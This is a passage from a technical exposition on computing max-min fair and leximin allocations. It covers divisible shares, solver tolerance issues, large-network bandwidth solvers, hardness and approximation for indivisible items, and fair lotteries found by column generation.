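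If $m$ linear inequalities describe the feasible set, the linear-programming method solves up to $n$ linear programs, each with all $m$ constraints. Water-filling takes at most $n$ steps, and each step only has to find which of the $m$ constraints binds first, so it takes $O(nm)$ operations. For 100 users and 1,000 constraints, this is on the order of 100,000 elementary operations. But water-filling needs the constraints written directly in terms of utilities, and in the network with several routes we first had to eliminate the route variables. Linear programs can keep those variables. Radunović and Le Boudec expect that eliminating them and then using water-filling will often be faster in practice.

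Without convexity, the procedure can return a bad answer with no warning. In the counterexample from the opening section where $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$ tie, no max-min fair vector exists. Radunović and Le Boudec's version of the procedure keeps a person free only if every remaining option that improves on the minimum gives that person more than 1. Neither person stays free, because $(1,3)$ gives the first person only 1 and $(3,1)$ gives the second person only 1. The procedure therefore stops at $(1,1)$, even though $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$ each give one person more and the other person the same.

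The version with test programs fails differently. Ogryczak and colleagues give an example where the only options are $(1,3)$ and $(2,1)$. The minimum is 1, but the first person could have 2 and the second could have 3. The tests therefore find nobody whose share must stay at 1, and the procedure cannot fix any share. The leximin optimum is $(1,3)$. Before using either version, we should therefore check that the type of problem guarantees a max-min fair vector. One proof is enough for every problem of that type.

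### Adding up the smallest utilities

The ordered-outcomes method of Ogryczak and Śliwiński maximises the smallest utility, then the sum of the two smallest, then the sum of the three smallest, and so on, keeping the earlier sums at their maximum. The result is leximin-optimal because, if two sorted vectors first differ at position $t$, their running sums also first differ at $t$, and in the same direction. The method does not need to identify the agents whose utility can't be raised further.

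To turn this into a linear program, we need a formula for the sum of the $t$ smallest utilities that doesn't require sorting them:

$$S_t(u) = \max_r \Big( t\,r - \sum_{j} \max(0,\, r - u_j) \Big).$$

Take $u = (4,6,9)$ and $t=2$. At $r=5$ the expression is $10 - 1 = 9$. At $r=6$ it is $12 - 2 = 10$, which is the sum of 4 and 6. At $r=10$ it is $20 - 6 - 4 - 1 = 9$. Raising $r$ by one unit adds $t$ to the expression and subtracts 1 for each person whose utility is below $r$. The expression therefore increases until $r$ reaches the $t$-th smallest utility, where it equals the sum of the $t$ smallest utilities.

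A linear program can't contain $\max(0, r-u_j)$ directly, so we replace it with a variable $d_j$ and require $d_j \ge 0$ and $d_j \ge r - u_j$. The objective subtracts $d_j$, so the solver makes $d_j$ as small as these two constraints allow.

The formula holds for each utility vector separately and never averages two options, so it doesn't need a convex set. With the options $(1,3)$ and $(2,1)$, the smallest utilities tie at 1, so the method compares the sums, 4 and 3, and picks $(1,3)$. If some of the underlying choices must be whole numbers, the programs become integer programs, which can take far longer to solve but still give the correct answer.

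The drawback is that the problem grows, because each level adds variables and constraints. By the last of $n$ levels there are $n^2$ extra constraints, or 2,500 for 50 people. On convex sets, Ogryczak and colleagues expect fixing stuck people to be faster, because one round often fixes several of them.

*Efficient Approximation Methods for Lexicographic Max-Min Optimization* (Śliwiński, 2024) measured running times on six networks with 11 to 37 nodes and a limited budget for adding link capacity. Each service had to use exactly one of three possible paths, so the feasible set was not convex. The exact method took between 2 and 8 seconds on average with 30 services and between 154 and 235 seconds with 50.

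His shortcut discards the constraints from earlier levels and instead sets a minimum utility for each person. After level $t$, that minimum is the lower of the person's current utility and the current $t$-th smallest utility. This reduced the computing time for 50 services to between 1 and 6 seconds. The total bandwidth for the worst-off half of the services was never more than 0.8% below the exact figure.

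The shortcut can still miss the optimum because it fixes who is worst off too early. Suppose the options are $(1,2,5)$ and $(2,1,9)$. They tie on the smallest utility and on the sum of the two smallest. If the solver's solution after the second level is $(1,2,5)$, the minimums are 1, 2 and 2. These exclude the leximin optimum, $(2,1,9)$, because its second utility is only 1.

### When a tiny error moves the result

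Solvers work to a limited precision, and even a small error can keep the procedure from finding the stuck people. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two people divide one unit, so the max-min value is 0.5. If the solver returns 0.49, the test programs show that either person could have 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49. Neither seems stuck, so the procedure may never end.

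The ordered-outcomes method always ends. Hartman and colleagues proved that if the solver reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best value at every step, the result is an approximate leximin optimum with factor $\alpha^2/(1-\alpha+\alpha^2)$, for any number of people. For a solver that reaches 90%, this factor is about 0.89, which means that, for every $k$, no other option can raise the $k$-th smallest utility by more than about 12% without lowering any of the $k-1$ smallest.

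Even with this guarantee, the result can be far from the leximin optimum. Abernethy and colleagues constructed a set in which an arbitrarily small error in the first step can cause this. Here are two members of that set for eight people, with utilities measured from a baseline so that they can be negative.

| Option | Person 1 | Persons 2 to 7 | Person 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin optimum | 0 | 0 each | 1 |
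| Nearby option | −0.0002 | 0.0001 each | 0.5 |

Suppose the solver's tolerance is 0.0004, so it may stop at any value within 0.0004 of the best. The best smallest utility is 0, but the solver may accept −0.0002. In the second step it looks for the largest second-smallest utility among options whose smallest is at least −0.0002. It finds 0.0001, which is better than the optimum's 0. The same thing happens in the next five steps, and by the eighth the accumulated constraints have excluded the optimum, so person 8 gets 0.5 instead of 1.

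A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because for every small $\varepsilon$ the set contains an option that gives $-\varepsilon/2$ to person 1, $\varepsilon/4$ to each of the next six and 0.5 to person 8. Each of these options is approximately optimal in Hartman and colleagues' sense, since the optimum is only imperceptibly better in the first position and is worse in the second.

This set isn't convex, but a convex set can have the same problem. Abernethy and colleagues give an example with three people. Person 1 has at most 0, person 3 has at most 1, and person 2 can have something only if both of the others give something up:

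$$u_2^2 \le (0-u_1)(1-u_3), \qquad -1 \le u_1 \le 0, \qquad 0 \le u_2, u_3 \le 1.$$

Leximin gives $(0,0,1)$ because it allows no loss to person 1. Suppose the solver has a tolerance of 0.001 and lets person 1 lose a millionth. Person 2 can then have 0.0005, and the solver keeps that amount as a requirement for the third step. By the inequality, person 3 must give up at least $0.0005^2/0.000001 = 0.25$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, if person 1 loses $\varepsilon^2$ and person 2 gains $\varepsilon/2$, person 3 must give up at least a quarter of a unit.

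Abernethy and colleagues call a set lexicographically stable if this can't happen. In a stable set, a small enough tolerance ensures that every entry of the sorted result either exceeds its leximin value or comes as close to it as we like. They proved that every convex polytope, meaning a bounded set defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, is stable. The feasible sets of the usual network problems are polytopes, so they are stable.

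The theorem doesn't specify how small the tolerance has to be. One of their line segments, which is a polytope and therefore stable, runs from $(\delta,\delta,1)$ to $(0,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ for a small positive $\delta$. The leximin solution is the first end, but if $\delta$ is a billionth, a solver with a tolerance of a millionth, a common default, can't reliably distinguish $\delta$ from 0 and may return the other end. Solving such a problem again with a different tolerance is a useful check, because a jump in the upper entries means that the result depends on rounding.

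We could also replace the sequence of programs with one smooth problem, minimising $\sum_i e^{-c u_i}$ for a large number $c$. The lowest utility then has by far the largest term, so raising it reduces the sum most. Abernethy and colleagues showed that on any stable set the result approaches the leximin optimum as $c$ grows. On every set, the two smallest utilities are at most $(\ln n)/c$ below their leximin values, which is about 0.02 for eight people and $c=100$. The other utilities can remain far below theirs until $c$ is very large, and on an unstable set the gap may never close. In the example with person 8, that person gets at most half of what leximin gives, however large $c$ is.

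### Large networks

Cloud companies divide the bandwidth between their data centres among very large numbers of users and have to redo the division whenever demand changes. In *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs*, Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) timed an exact solver and SWAN, Microsoft's approximate solver, on a network of about 200 nodes and 500 links where shares are recomputed every five minutes. Both solvers took more than five minutes for nearly half the traffic they tried.

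While a solver runs, the network keeps using the old division. On a five-hour record of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, a solver that needed ten minutes achieved 20–60% less fairness and 10–30% less total throughput than one that finished on time. An exact division based on out-of-date demands can therefore be less fair than a rough one.

A single program can combine all the levels by maximising the smallest rate plus $\varepsilon$ times the second smallest, plus $\varepsilon^2$ times the third, and so on. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, this gives exactly the max-min fair rates. However, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the hundredth smallest rate has weight $10^{-99}$. Computers typically keep about 16 significant digits, so rounding removes most of the users from the sum. The program also needs many extra constraints to sort the rates.

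Namyar and colleagues avoid both problems by ranking ranges of rates instead of individual users. Their "geometric binner", one of the Soroush solvers, splits each user's rate into bins, for example from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8. It gives each bin a much smaller weight than the one before, so a user fills the lower bins first. If each bin's upper limit is $\alpha$ times the previous one's, every user gets between $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$ times their exact max-min fair rate. The number of bins depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest requests, not on the number of users. With $\alpha=2$, about 20 bins cover requests that differ by a factor of a million.

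The solver loses precision within each bin. Suppose two users share a link of 6 units. Each fills the first two bins and reaches 2 units. The last 2 units fall in the bin from 2 to 4, where a unit has the same weight for either user, so the solver may return $(4,2)$ instead of $(3,3)$.

Another Soroush solver adapts water-filling to users with several routes. It treats each route as a separate user and repeatedly lowers the weight of a user's crowded routes. In the earlier network with several routes, if the direct link carries only half a unit, the exact answer is $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$. The first sender begins with a third of the shared link, then gets $\tfrac27$, $\tfrac{4}{15}$ and so on, approaching the correct quarter. The weights typically settle within 5 to 10 rounds. The method can settle on allocations that are not max-min fair, so it gives no guarantee for any individual user.

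Namyar and colleagues ran the solvers on more than 640 combinations of network and traffic. These are their average speeds under heavy load, relative to SWAN.

| Solver | Speed | Guarantee for each user's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence of programs | 4.3 times slower | Exact |
| SWAN | — | Within a factor of $\alpha$ |
| Geometric binner | 4.5 times faster | Within a factor of $\alpha$ |
| Adaptive water-filling | 21.4 times faster | None |

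Another solver runs adaptive water-filling to estimate the order of the users, then puts an equal number of users in each bin. It was a little slower than the geometric binner but came closest to the exact rates. On a test with 8,192 computing jobs competing for graphics processors, it was as fair as the exact method and about 100 times faster.

The fairness scores can be high even when one user gets far less than the exact rate. For each user, Namyar and colleagues compute the ratio of the smaller to the larger of the received rate and the exact rate, then take the geometric mean over all users. If 999 users get exactly the right rate and one gets a tenth of it, the score is 0.998. An operator who cares about that one user should look at the lowest ratio, or use the geometric binner, which limits how far each user's rate can be from the exact rate.

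Microsoft chose the geometric binner for Azure. Over a month on a network with thousands of nodes, it ran 2.4 times faster on average than the previous solver, and up to 5.4 times faster, with no loss of fairness or throughput. The previous solver was also approximate and had the same guarantee, so the comparison doesn't show how far the rates were from the exact ones.

### Resources that arrive over time

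All these methods assume that we know the whole feasible set before dividing anything. A charity that receives grants monthly, however, has to distribute each one without knowing how large the next will be or who will be eligible for it. A natural version of water-filling gives each new grant to the eligible people who have received least so far, and raises their totals together once they are level.

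Water-filling doesn't always give the max-min fair result when units must be divided as they arrive. Suppose Ann and Ben are both eligible for a first unit, and a second unit then arrives that only Ann may have. Water-filling splits the first unit evenly and ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$, whereas giving the whole first unit to Ben would have led to $(1,1)$. But if we had given Ben more than half of the first unit and only he had been eligible for the second, Ann would have ended with less than half a unit.

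Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026), in *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*, proved that no policy does better than water-filling in the worst case, where an opponent chooses each new resource and its eligible recipients after seeing the earlier decisions. They measure a policy by how far its result falls short of the best one in hindsight. The theorem covers every objective that never improves when we move resources from a poorer person to a richer one, including Nash welfare. It holds for any number of people and any total amount, and knowing either in advance wouldn't allow a better policy. It assumes that each person's utility equals the amount they receive.

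## Computing the solution for indivisible items and lotteries

When shares are divisible, we can find the leximin optimum by solving a series of linear programs. With indivisible items, the difficulty depends on how many items each person can receive. If everyone gets exactly one, fast algorithms find the exact answer. If people can receive bundles, even the max-min value for two people is hard to compute. With lotteries, we can use linear programs again, but they have one variable for every possible allocation.

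### One item each

In *Finding leximin-optimal solutions using constraint programming*, Bouveret and Lemaître work through a small example in which three people each take one object. I have added the names.

| | Dora | Emil | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Tent | 7 | 8 | 1 |

To test whether everyone can have at least 3, we draw a line between each person and each object they value at 3 or more. Then we look for a perfect matching, which uses these lines to pair each person with a different object. The only missing line is between Fay and the tent, and a perfect matching exists. With a threshold of 5, the radio has no lines, so there is no perfect matching. The max-min value is therefore 3.

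*Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) proves that this test is always exact. The max-min value must be one of the numbers in the table, so we can sort them and find it by binary search. For 100 people and 100 objects, this takes about 14 tests, and fast algorithms for finding matchings have existed for decades.

Four of the six possible assignments have a smallest utility of 3, so the threshold test doesn't settle the leximin optimum. If utilities are whole numbers, we can find it by minimising a single sum:

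$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n+1)^{-u_i}.$$

To see why, suppose the sorted vectors of $u$ and $v$ first differ at position $k$, where $v$ has $a$ and $u$ has at least $a+1$. The terms before $k$ cancel. The remaining terms of $v$ include $(n+1)^{-a}$. At most $n$ terms of $u$ remain, each at most $(n+1)^{-(a+1)}$, so their sum is at most $\frac{n}{n+1}(n+1)^{-a}$. The sum for $u$ is therefore smaller. For the three options in the opening section, the base is 4 and the sums are about 0.0117 for A, 0.0042 for B and 0.0156 for C, which ranks them B, A, C, as leximin does.

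Murota and Tamura (2025) state this result for any set of whole-number vectors, convex or not, and with a base of only $n$, in *Two Proofs of a Structural Theorem of Decreasing Minimization*. The sum being minimized is the exponential sum $\sum_i e^{-c u_i}$ from the previous section, with $c$ at least $\ln n$. In that section the solution only approached the leximin optimum as $c$ grew, but for whole numbers it is exactly leximin-optimal.

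When each person gets one object, each term of the sum depends only on one person and their object. Minimising the sum is therefore the assignment problem, which asks for the perfect matching with the smallest total. Leximin depends only on the order of the utilities, so we can keep the exponents from growing with the utilities by replacing each one with its rank among the numbers in the table. In the example, 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 become 1 to 6. The best matching gives Dora the tent, Emil the bicycle and Fay the radio, for utilities of $(7,9,3)$ and a sum of about 0.0667. The next best, $(3,8,7)$, has a sum of about 0.0674.

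Leximin with one item each can therefore be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. However, the numbers involved can be very large. For 100 people there may be 10,000 ranks, and $101^{10{,}000}$ has about 20,000 digits. A matching algorithm only adds, subtracts and compares costs, so a program can avoid these numbers by storing how many people are at each rank.

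### When the sum runs out of digits

The single sum also turns leximin into an ordinary minimisation for other problems, which any solver might handle. But each extra unit of utility makes a term $n+1$ times smaller. With 100 people, each unit uses up two of a computer's 16 or so significant digits, so the computer can distinguish only about eight consecutive levels of utility. Optimisation software with a tolerance of one millionth can distinguish about three.

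Rounding can cause errors even with three people. In option C, the terms for the two 60s are about $10^{-36}$ each, and adding them to 0.0156 changes none of the stored digits. The computer would treat $(3,60,60)$ and $(3,40,40)$ as equally good. Exact arithmetic avoids the error, but with 100 people and utilities of up to 1,000, the numbers have about 2,000 digits. Utilities measured in tenths have to be multiplied by ten first, which makes the exponents ten times as large.

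When people receive bundles and each person's utility is the sum of their items' values, $(n+1)^{-u_i}$ is a product with one factor per item, so it can't go directly into a linear program.

Bouveret and Lemaître recommend working level by level instead. In the example with the tent, their method asks for the largest $y$ that all three people can reach, which is 3, and this excludes two of the six assignments. Then it asks for the largest $y$ that at least two people can reach, which is 7 and excludes one more. The largest $y$ that one person can reach is 9, and only $(7,9,3)$ remains. For the $k$-th level, the constraints are

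$$u_i \ge y - M\delta_i, \qquad \sum_i \delta_i \le k-1, \qquad \delta_i \in \{0,1\},$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on utility. Setting $\delta_i=1$ exempts person $i$ from the requirement, and the second constraint allows $k-1$ exemptions. No number in the program is larger than $M$.

Another of their methods starts with any solution, searches for one that leximin ranks higher, and repeats until none exists. If the search runs out of time, the best solution found so far is still usable, which is not always true of a level-by-level method that stops early.

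### Two people and a pile of items

Suppose two heirs share five items worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 to both of them. The values total 30, so the best possible result is 15 each, which they get by splitting the items into $\{8,7\}$ and $\{6,5,4\}$. With 50 items, there are about 560 trillion ways to split them into two groups, and deciding whether any of these splits is exactly even is a hard problem called Partition. Any algorithm that computes the max-min value also solves Partition, because the max-min value is half the total exactly when an even split exists.

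Partition is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and P would equal NP. This hardness arises even when there are only two people and they agree on the value of every item, so it doesn't depend on conflicting tastes.

For two people, the difficulty also depends on large numbers. If 50 items have whole-number values that total 10,000, we can go through the items one by one, keeping a table of every total that some subset reaches. This takes about 500,000 steps. With 30-digit values, the table would be too long to compute. *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (Gupta and Seetharaman, 2026) cites a proof by Aziz and colleagues that when the number of people is unlimited, the problem is hard even if all the values are small.

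Scaling by maximin shares, which gave leximin its strongest guarantee in the section on indivisible items, makes the computation even harder. Gupta and Seetharaman proved that deciding whether everyone can have a full share is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, even for five people. Roughly, the problem is as hard as any that a fast algorithm could solve if it had instant answers to any number of NP questions. Checking a proposed allocation is also hard, because it requires computing the shares.

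### How close a fast algorithm can come

The exact max-min value is impractical to compute for large problems, so researchers look for fast algorithms that get within a known factor of it. They call this the Santa Claus problem, with the items as presents and the people as children. Some authors use the name only for the restricted case, in which each present has the same value to every child who wants it and no value to the others.

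Bezáková and Dani proved in 2005 that getting within any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard. A construction based on three-way matching shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose we have a list of possible trips, each naming a driver, a van and a route, and we want to select trips that use every driver, van and route exactly once. This problem is NP-hard. We turn it into a division of presents as follows:

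- Each trip on the list becomes a child.
- Each van and each route becomes a present worth 1 to every trip that names it.
- A driver who appears on $k$ trips adds $k-1$ vouchers, each worth 2 to any of those trips.

If a perfect selection exists, the selected trips take their own van and route, the others take vouchers, and every trip has 2. Conversely, suppose every trip has 2. There is one voucher too few for each driver, so at least one trip per driver must have taken its van and route. There are only enough vans and routes for one such trip per driver, so these trips form a perfect selection. Therefore, if no perfect selection exists, some trip gets at most 1. An algorithm that always came within a factor of less than 2 of the optimum would tell these cases apart. Every present has one fixed value, so the hardness also applies to the restricted case.

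The construction relies on presents as large as a child's whole target. When all the items are small, a much better guarantee is possible. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) reports that Bezáková and Dani also showed that some allocation gives everyone at least the max-min value minus the value of the largest single item. To find one, we solve a linear program that treats the items as divisible, then give each divided item whole to one person so that nobody loses more than one item. If the max-min value is 20 and no item is worth more than 1, everyone gets at least 19, but if one item can be worth 20, the guarantee is zero.

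Much less is known about additive values in general. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ of the max-min value for $n$ people. An older algorithm by Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna reaches a factor of about $m^{\varepsilon}$ for $m$ items and any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, but the exponent in its running time grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. With somewhat more than polynomial time, the same method gives a factor that grows only like a power of $\log m$. Bamas, Morell and Rohwedder (2024), in *The Submodular Santa Claus Problem*, extended these guarantees to submodular values, for which an item adds less as the bundle grows. For additive values, the proven limit is a factor of 2, while the best guarantees still grow with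 the size of the problem, and nobody knows where between them the best achievable factor lies.

| How people value items | Best factor in polynomial time | What is known to be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same additive values | Any factor above 1 | An exact algorithm, unless P = NP |
| Each item has one value, but some people don't want it | 4 | Any factor below 2, unless P = NP |
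| Additive values that differ freely | About $\sqrt{n}$, or $m^{\varepsilon}$ | Any factor below 2, unless P = NP |
| Subadditive values | About $\sqrt{n}$ | Much better than $\sqrt{n}$ |

Values are subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Such values can be too complicated to write down, so the algorithm asks people which bundle they would buy at given prices. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm that asks a polynomial number of questions can guarantee a factor much better than $\sqrt{n}$, however long it computes between questions. The limit therefore holds whether or not P equals NP.

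Most work on the restricted case uses the configuration linear program. We fix a target $T$ and list, for each person, every bundle worth at least $T$ to them. The program gives each person fractions of these bundles that add up to one, without using any item more than once in total. The largest feasible target, $T^*$, is at least the max-min value, because an allocation of whole items is a special case. We can compute $T^*$ as precisely as we like in polynomial time, even though the list of bundles is very long.

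The program's integrality gap is the largest possible ratio of $T^*$ to the true max-min value. *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (Boehmer and Huang, November 2026) proves that it is at most 3.4, down from 3.534. The proof considers, for each person, every minimal bundle worth at least $T^*/3.4$ to them. It then uses a theorem from topology to show that we can choose one of these bundles per person so that no two share an item, but the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find them. If $T^*$ is 34, we know that the max-min value is between 10 and 34, but the best polynomial-time algorithm for dividing the presents, by Cheng and Mao, only guarantees 8.5.

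Progress on chores would help too. Making the heaviest burden as light as possible is the problem computer scientists study when they assign jobs to machines. According to *Lift-and-Project Integrality Gaps for Santa Claus* (2024), an algorithm within a factor of $2-1/\alpha$ of the optimum for that problem would give one within a factor of just over $\alpha$ for max-min allocation of goods. For example, a factor of 1.9 for chores would give a factor of about 10 for goods, which would be the first constant factor for additive values in general.

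I doubt anyone dividing real goods should want these approximation guarantees when an exact answer is available. A factor of 4 permits an allocation that leaves someone with 25 when everybody could have had 100, and it doesn't constrain what the second worst-off person gets. Śliwiński's exact method handled 50 services in minutes. The theory matters more for problems with thousands of people, and it is also a warning that no solver will be fast on every input.

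### Lotteries over a list too long to write

A lottery gives each allocation $A$ a probability $x_A$, and person $i$'s expected utility is the sum of $x_A u_i(A)$ over all allocations. This is linear in the probabilities, so a linear program finds the max-min value:

$$\max M \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_A x_A\,u_i(A) \ge M \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_A x_A = 1, \qquad x_A \ge 0.$$

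To reach the leximin optimum, we fix the stuck people and repeat, as with divisible shares.

In the classroom problem, each of $n$ schools goes to one of $m$ buildings or to none, so there are up to $(m+1)^n$ allocations, which is more than $10^{28}$ for 15 schools and 75 buildings. Kurokawa and colleagues use one variable for each set of schools that the district can serve together, instead of one for each allocation, because a school cares only whether it gets its rooms. That still leaves up to 32,768 sets for 15 schools and about $10^{90}$ for 300.

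The four-school example from the section on guarantees is small enough to solve by hand. Ash needs Hill's only room, Cedar needs one of Lake's two rooms, Dale needs both of Lake's rooms, and Birch needs one room in either building. We only have to consider three sets of schools, because every other set the district can serve is contained in one of them.

| Allocation | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dale | Leximin probability |
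|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash at Hill, Birch and Cedar at Lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ash at Hill, Dale at Lake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Birch at Hill, Dale at Lake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Every row serves exactly one of Cedar and Dale, so leximin fixes each one's chance at 1/2, and the allocation in the top row therefore has probability 1/2. Splitting the remaining 1/2 equally between the other two rows, 1/4 each, gives Ash and Birch the same chance, 3/4.

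For larger problems, we need a way to find the few useful rows without writing out the rest. Suppose we give each school a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and score an allocation by the total weight of the schools it serves. If no allocation scores more than $\delta$, then no lottery has an average score above $\delta$. A lottery's average score is the weighted average of the schools' chances of being served, so the worst-off school's chance is also at most $\delta$. Every set of weights therefore gives an upper limit on the max-min value. The dual of the linear program is to find the weights that give the lowest limit, which equals the max-min value by the duality theorem of linear programming.

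The dual has only one variable per school, plus $\delta$. It has one constraint per allocation, but we don't have to list them. For any given weights, we only need the allocation with the highest score, and we can find it with an integer program that chooses which school goes to which building. In the example, the search could run like this:

1. With equal weights of 1/4, the best allocation serves Ash, Birch and Cedar and scores 3/4.
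2. Dale isn't served by that allocation, so we put all the weight on Dale. The integer program finds Ash with Dale, which scores 1.
3. Weights of 1/2 on Birch and 1/2 on Dale reduce both known allocations to 1/2. The integer program finds Birch with Dale, which scores 1.
4. Weights of 1/2 on Cedar and 1/2 on Dale reduce all three to 1/2. The integer program finds nothing better, so the max-min value is 1/2.

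Cedar and Dale have positive weights at the end, so they are stuck, and we fix their chances at 1/2. In the next round, weights of 1/2 on each of Ash, Birch and Dale give every allocation a score of exactly 1, so the three schools' chances sum to at most 2. Dale must keep at least 1/2, which leaves at most 3/2 for Ash and Birch together, so the worse-off of the two can't have more than 3/4.

Operations researchers call this technique column generation because each solution to the integer program adds a column to a smaller version of the original linear program. Kurokawa and colleagues choose the weights with the ellipsoid method, which is guaranteed to need only polynomially many of these solutions. They then solve a small linear program over the allocations found to get the lottery.

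The integer programs remain hard in theory. Suppose one building has $T$ free rooms and the schools need $2T$ rooms in total. If every school has a chance of at least 1/2, the expected number of rooms in use is at least $T$, so the building must be full in every allocation that the lottery uses, and the schools left out must also need exactly $T$ rooms. Leximin can therefore give every school 1/2 only if the schools' needs split into two equal halves, which is the Partition problem again. If every school needs just one room, the integer program becomes a matching problem and the whole computation takes polynomial time.

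### What happened to the classroom project

Kurokawa and colleagues compared the direct method, which lists the sets of schools, with the dual method. They generated test problems with 5 to 20 buildings per school and drew the numbers of rooms from distributions fitted to the district's records. The direct method couldn't handle more than 15 schools. On a dual-core desktop computer, the dual method solved problems with 300 schools in a little over three minutes on average. No American school district had that many charter schools. The dual method took less than two hours for 1,130 schools, about as many charter schools as in all of California.

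The dual method was faster because it solved less than 1% as many integer programs as the direct method. The lotteries were simple, with an average of fewer than eight allocations each. The program needed fewer than three rounds on average because many schools ended up with the same chance. These figures come from simulated problems, so the program could run more slowly for a district with an unusual pattern of needs.

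The district's request came from an official who had read about fair division in the New York Times. In January 2015 the district began asking charter schools to list the buildings they would accept, to compare the algorithm's results with its own manual allocation. It ended the collaboration that April, before making the comparison, and Kurokawa and colleagues write that they don't know why.

They do report that presenting the method as a "lottery" made it easy to understand but brought bad associations and legal objections, even though many charter schools admit pupils by lottery. They concluded that more technical terms would have worked better. These problems may have influenced the district's decision, but they could equally have had nothing to do with it. I think the advice to use technical terms is doubtful for anyone planning a similar project, since the people who lose a draw will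 eventually find out that it was one.

### From total welfare to leximin

The integer program in the dual method maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so if we can maximise utilitarian welfare for any set of weights, we can also find a leximin lottery. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method that uses the welfare solver as a black box. Kawase and Sumita had earlier done the same for the max-min value when dividing indivisible goods.

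The solver receives a non-negative weight $c_i$ for each person and returns one allocation whose weighted total $\sum_i c_i u_i$ is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible. With an exact solver ($\alpha=1$), the method returns an exact leximin lottery over a polynomial number of allocations. A solver that works only when each person's utilities add up to 1, for example, may fail because the weights multiply different people's utilities by different constants.

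For additive goods, an exact solver simply gives each item to the person with the largest weighted value for it. An exact leximin lottery therefore takes only polynomial time to compute, although finding the max-min value without lotteries is NP-hard. Lotteries are much easier here because the two heirs, for example, can toss a coin for the whole pile, which gives each an expected value of 15 without anyone having to look for an even split.

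The outer loop is the ordered-outcomes method from the previous section. Hartman and colleagues adapted it to approximate solvers in 2023, but for several hard problems they couldn't build such a solver for the later steps. The newer method needs only a weaker kind, called a shallow solver. It adds an allocation that gives everybody nothing, and requires the solver's answer at each step to be at least as good as any lottery that uses this empty allocation with probability $1-\alpha$ or more.

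An approximate welfare solver is enough for this. Suppose $\alpha=0.9$ and, for some weights, the best score the solver finds is 0.45. Then no allocation can score more than $0.45/0.9=0.5$. A lottery that gives everybody nothing at least 10% of the time averages at most 0.45, so it can't exceed the limit we computed from the solver's answer.

The result is approximately leximin in the following sense. A lottery $x$ with expected utilities $E(x)$ is an $\alpha$-leximin-approximation if

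$$E(x) \succeq \alpha\,E(y) \quad \text{for every lottery } y,$$

where $\succeq$ means that leximin ranks the left side at least as high. In other words, $x$ has to match or beat every other lottery after we shrink all of that lottery's utilities by the factor $\alpha$. The proof is short. Suppose that the shrunken version of some $y$ ranked above $x$. We could produce exactly those shrunken utilities by using $y$ with probability $\alpha$ and the empty allocation otherwise. At the first position where the two sorted vectors differ, this mixed lottery would have beaten the shallow solver's answer, which is impossible.

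The factor therefore carries over unchanged, so a welfare solver that reaches 90% of the optimum gives a 0.9-leximin-approximation. This 0.9 is not directly comparable to the 0.89 of the 2023 method, because the two factors measure different things. In the four-school example, leximin gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75)$, and shrinking this by 0.9 gives $(0.45, 0.45, 0.675, 0.675)$. A wasteful lottery that gives every school 0.46 ranks above the shrunken vector, because 0.46 is more than 0.45 at the first position and later positions only matter in a tie. The lottery therefore meets the newer definition, even though Ash and Birch lose well over a third of their chances.

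The 2023 definition rejects this lottery, because leximin raises the third smallest utility from 0.46 to 0.75 without lowering the two below it, and a factor of 0.9 allows a rise of only about 11%. Every lottery that meets the older definition for some $\alpha$ also meets the newer one for the same $\alpha$, but not the other way round. Someone who uses an approximate solver should therefore check the upper entries of the result to see whether anyone could gain without making others worse off.

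The approximation factor we can achieve depends on the welfare problem. For submodular values, doing better than $1-1/e$, or about 63%, is NP-hard even for lotteries. Hartman and colleagues achieve this factor with high probability, and 50% with certainty.

They also consider events with limited capacity, where each group attends only if all its members get in. Maximising welfare is then a single-knapsack problem, which can be solved to any chosen accuracy in time that grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. The classroom problem with a single building has the same form, so although the hardness of Partition rules out fast exact answers there, fast answers within 1% are still possible. The same holds when a city draws lots between possible sets of public projects that fit its budget, if residents' values are additive.

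Because these guarantees concern expected utilities, the method may return either the coin toss for the whole pile or the even split. A family that objects to one heir ending up with nothing can remove lopsided allocations from the list before running the method. The welfare solver then has to find the best remaining allocation, and it can no longer do so by giving each item to whoever values it most.

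## Estimating how much total welfare will be lost

The leximin ranking doesn't depend on total utility, so a group that adopts it may give up a sliver of the possible total or nearly all of it. The price of fairness expresses the loss as a share of the best total:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{S^* - S_{\text{fair}}}{S^*}$$

$S^*$ is the largest sum of utilities among the feasible options, and $S_{\text{fair}}$ is the sum under the fair rule. In the opening example, where leximin selects B instead of C, the price of fairness is 104/123, or about 85%.

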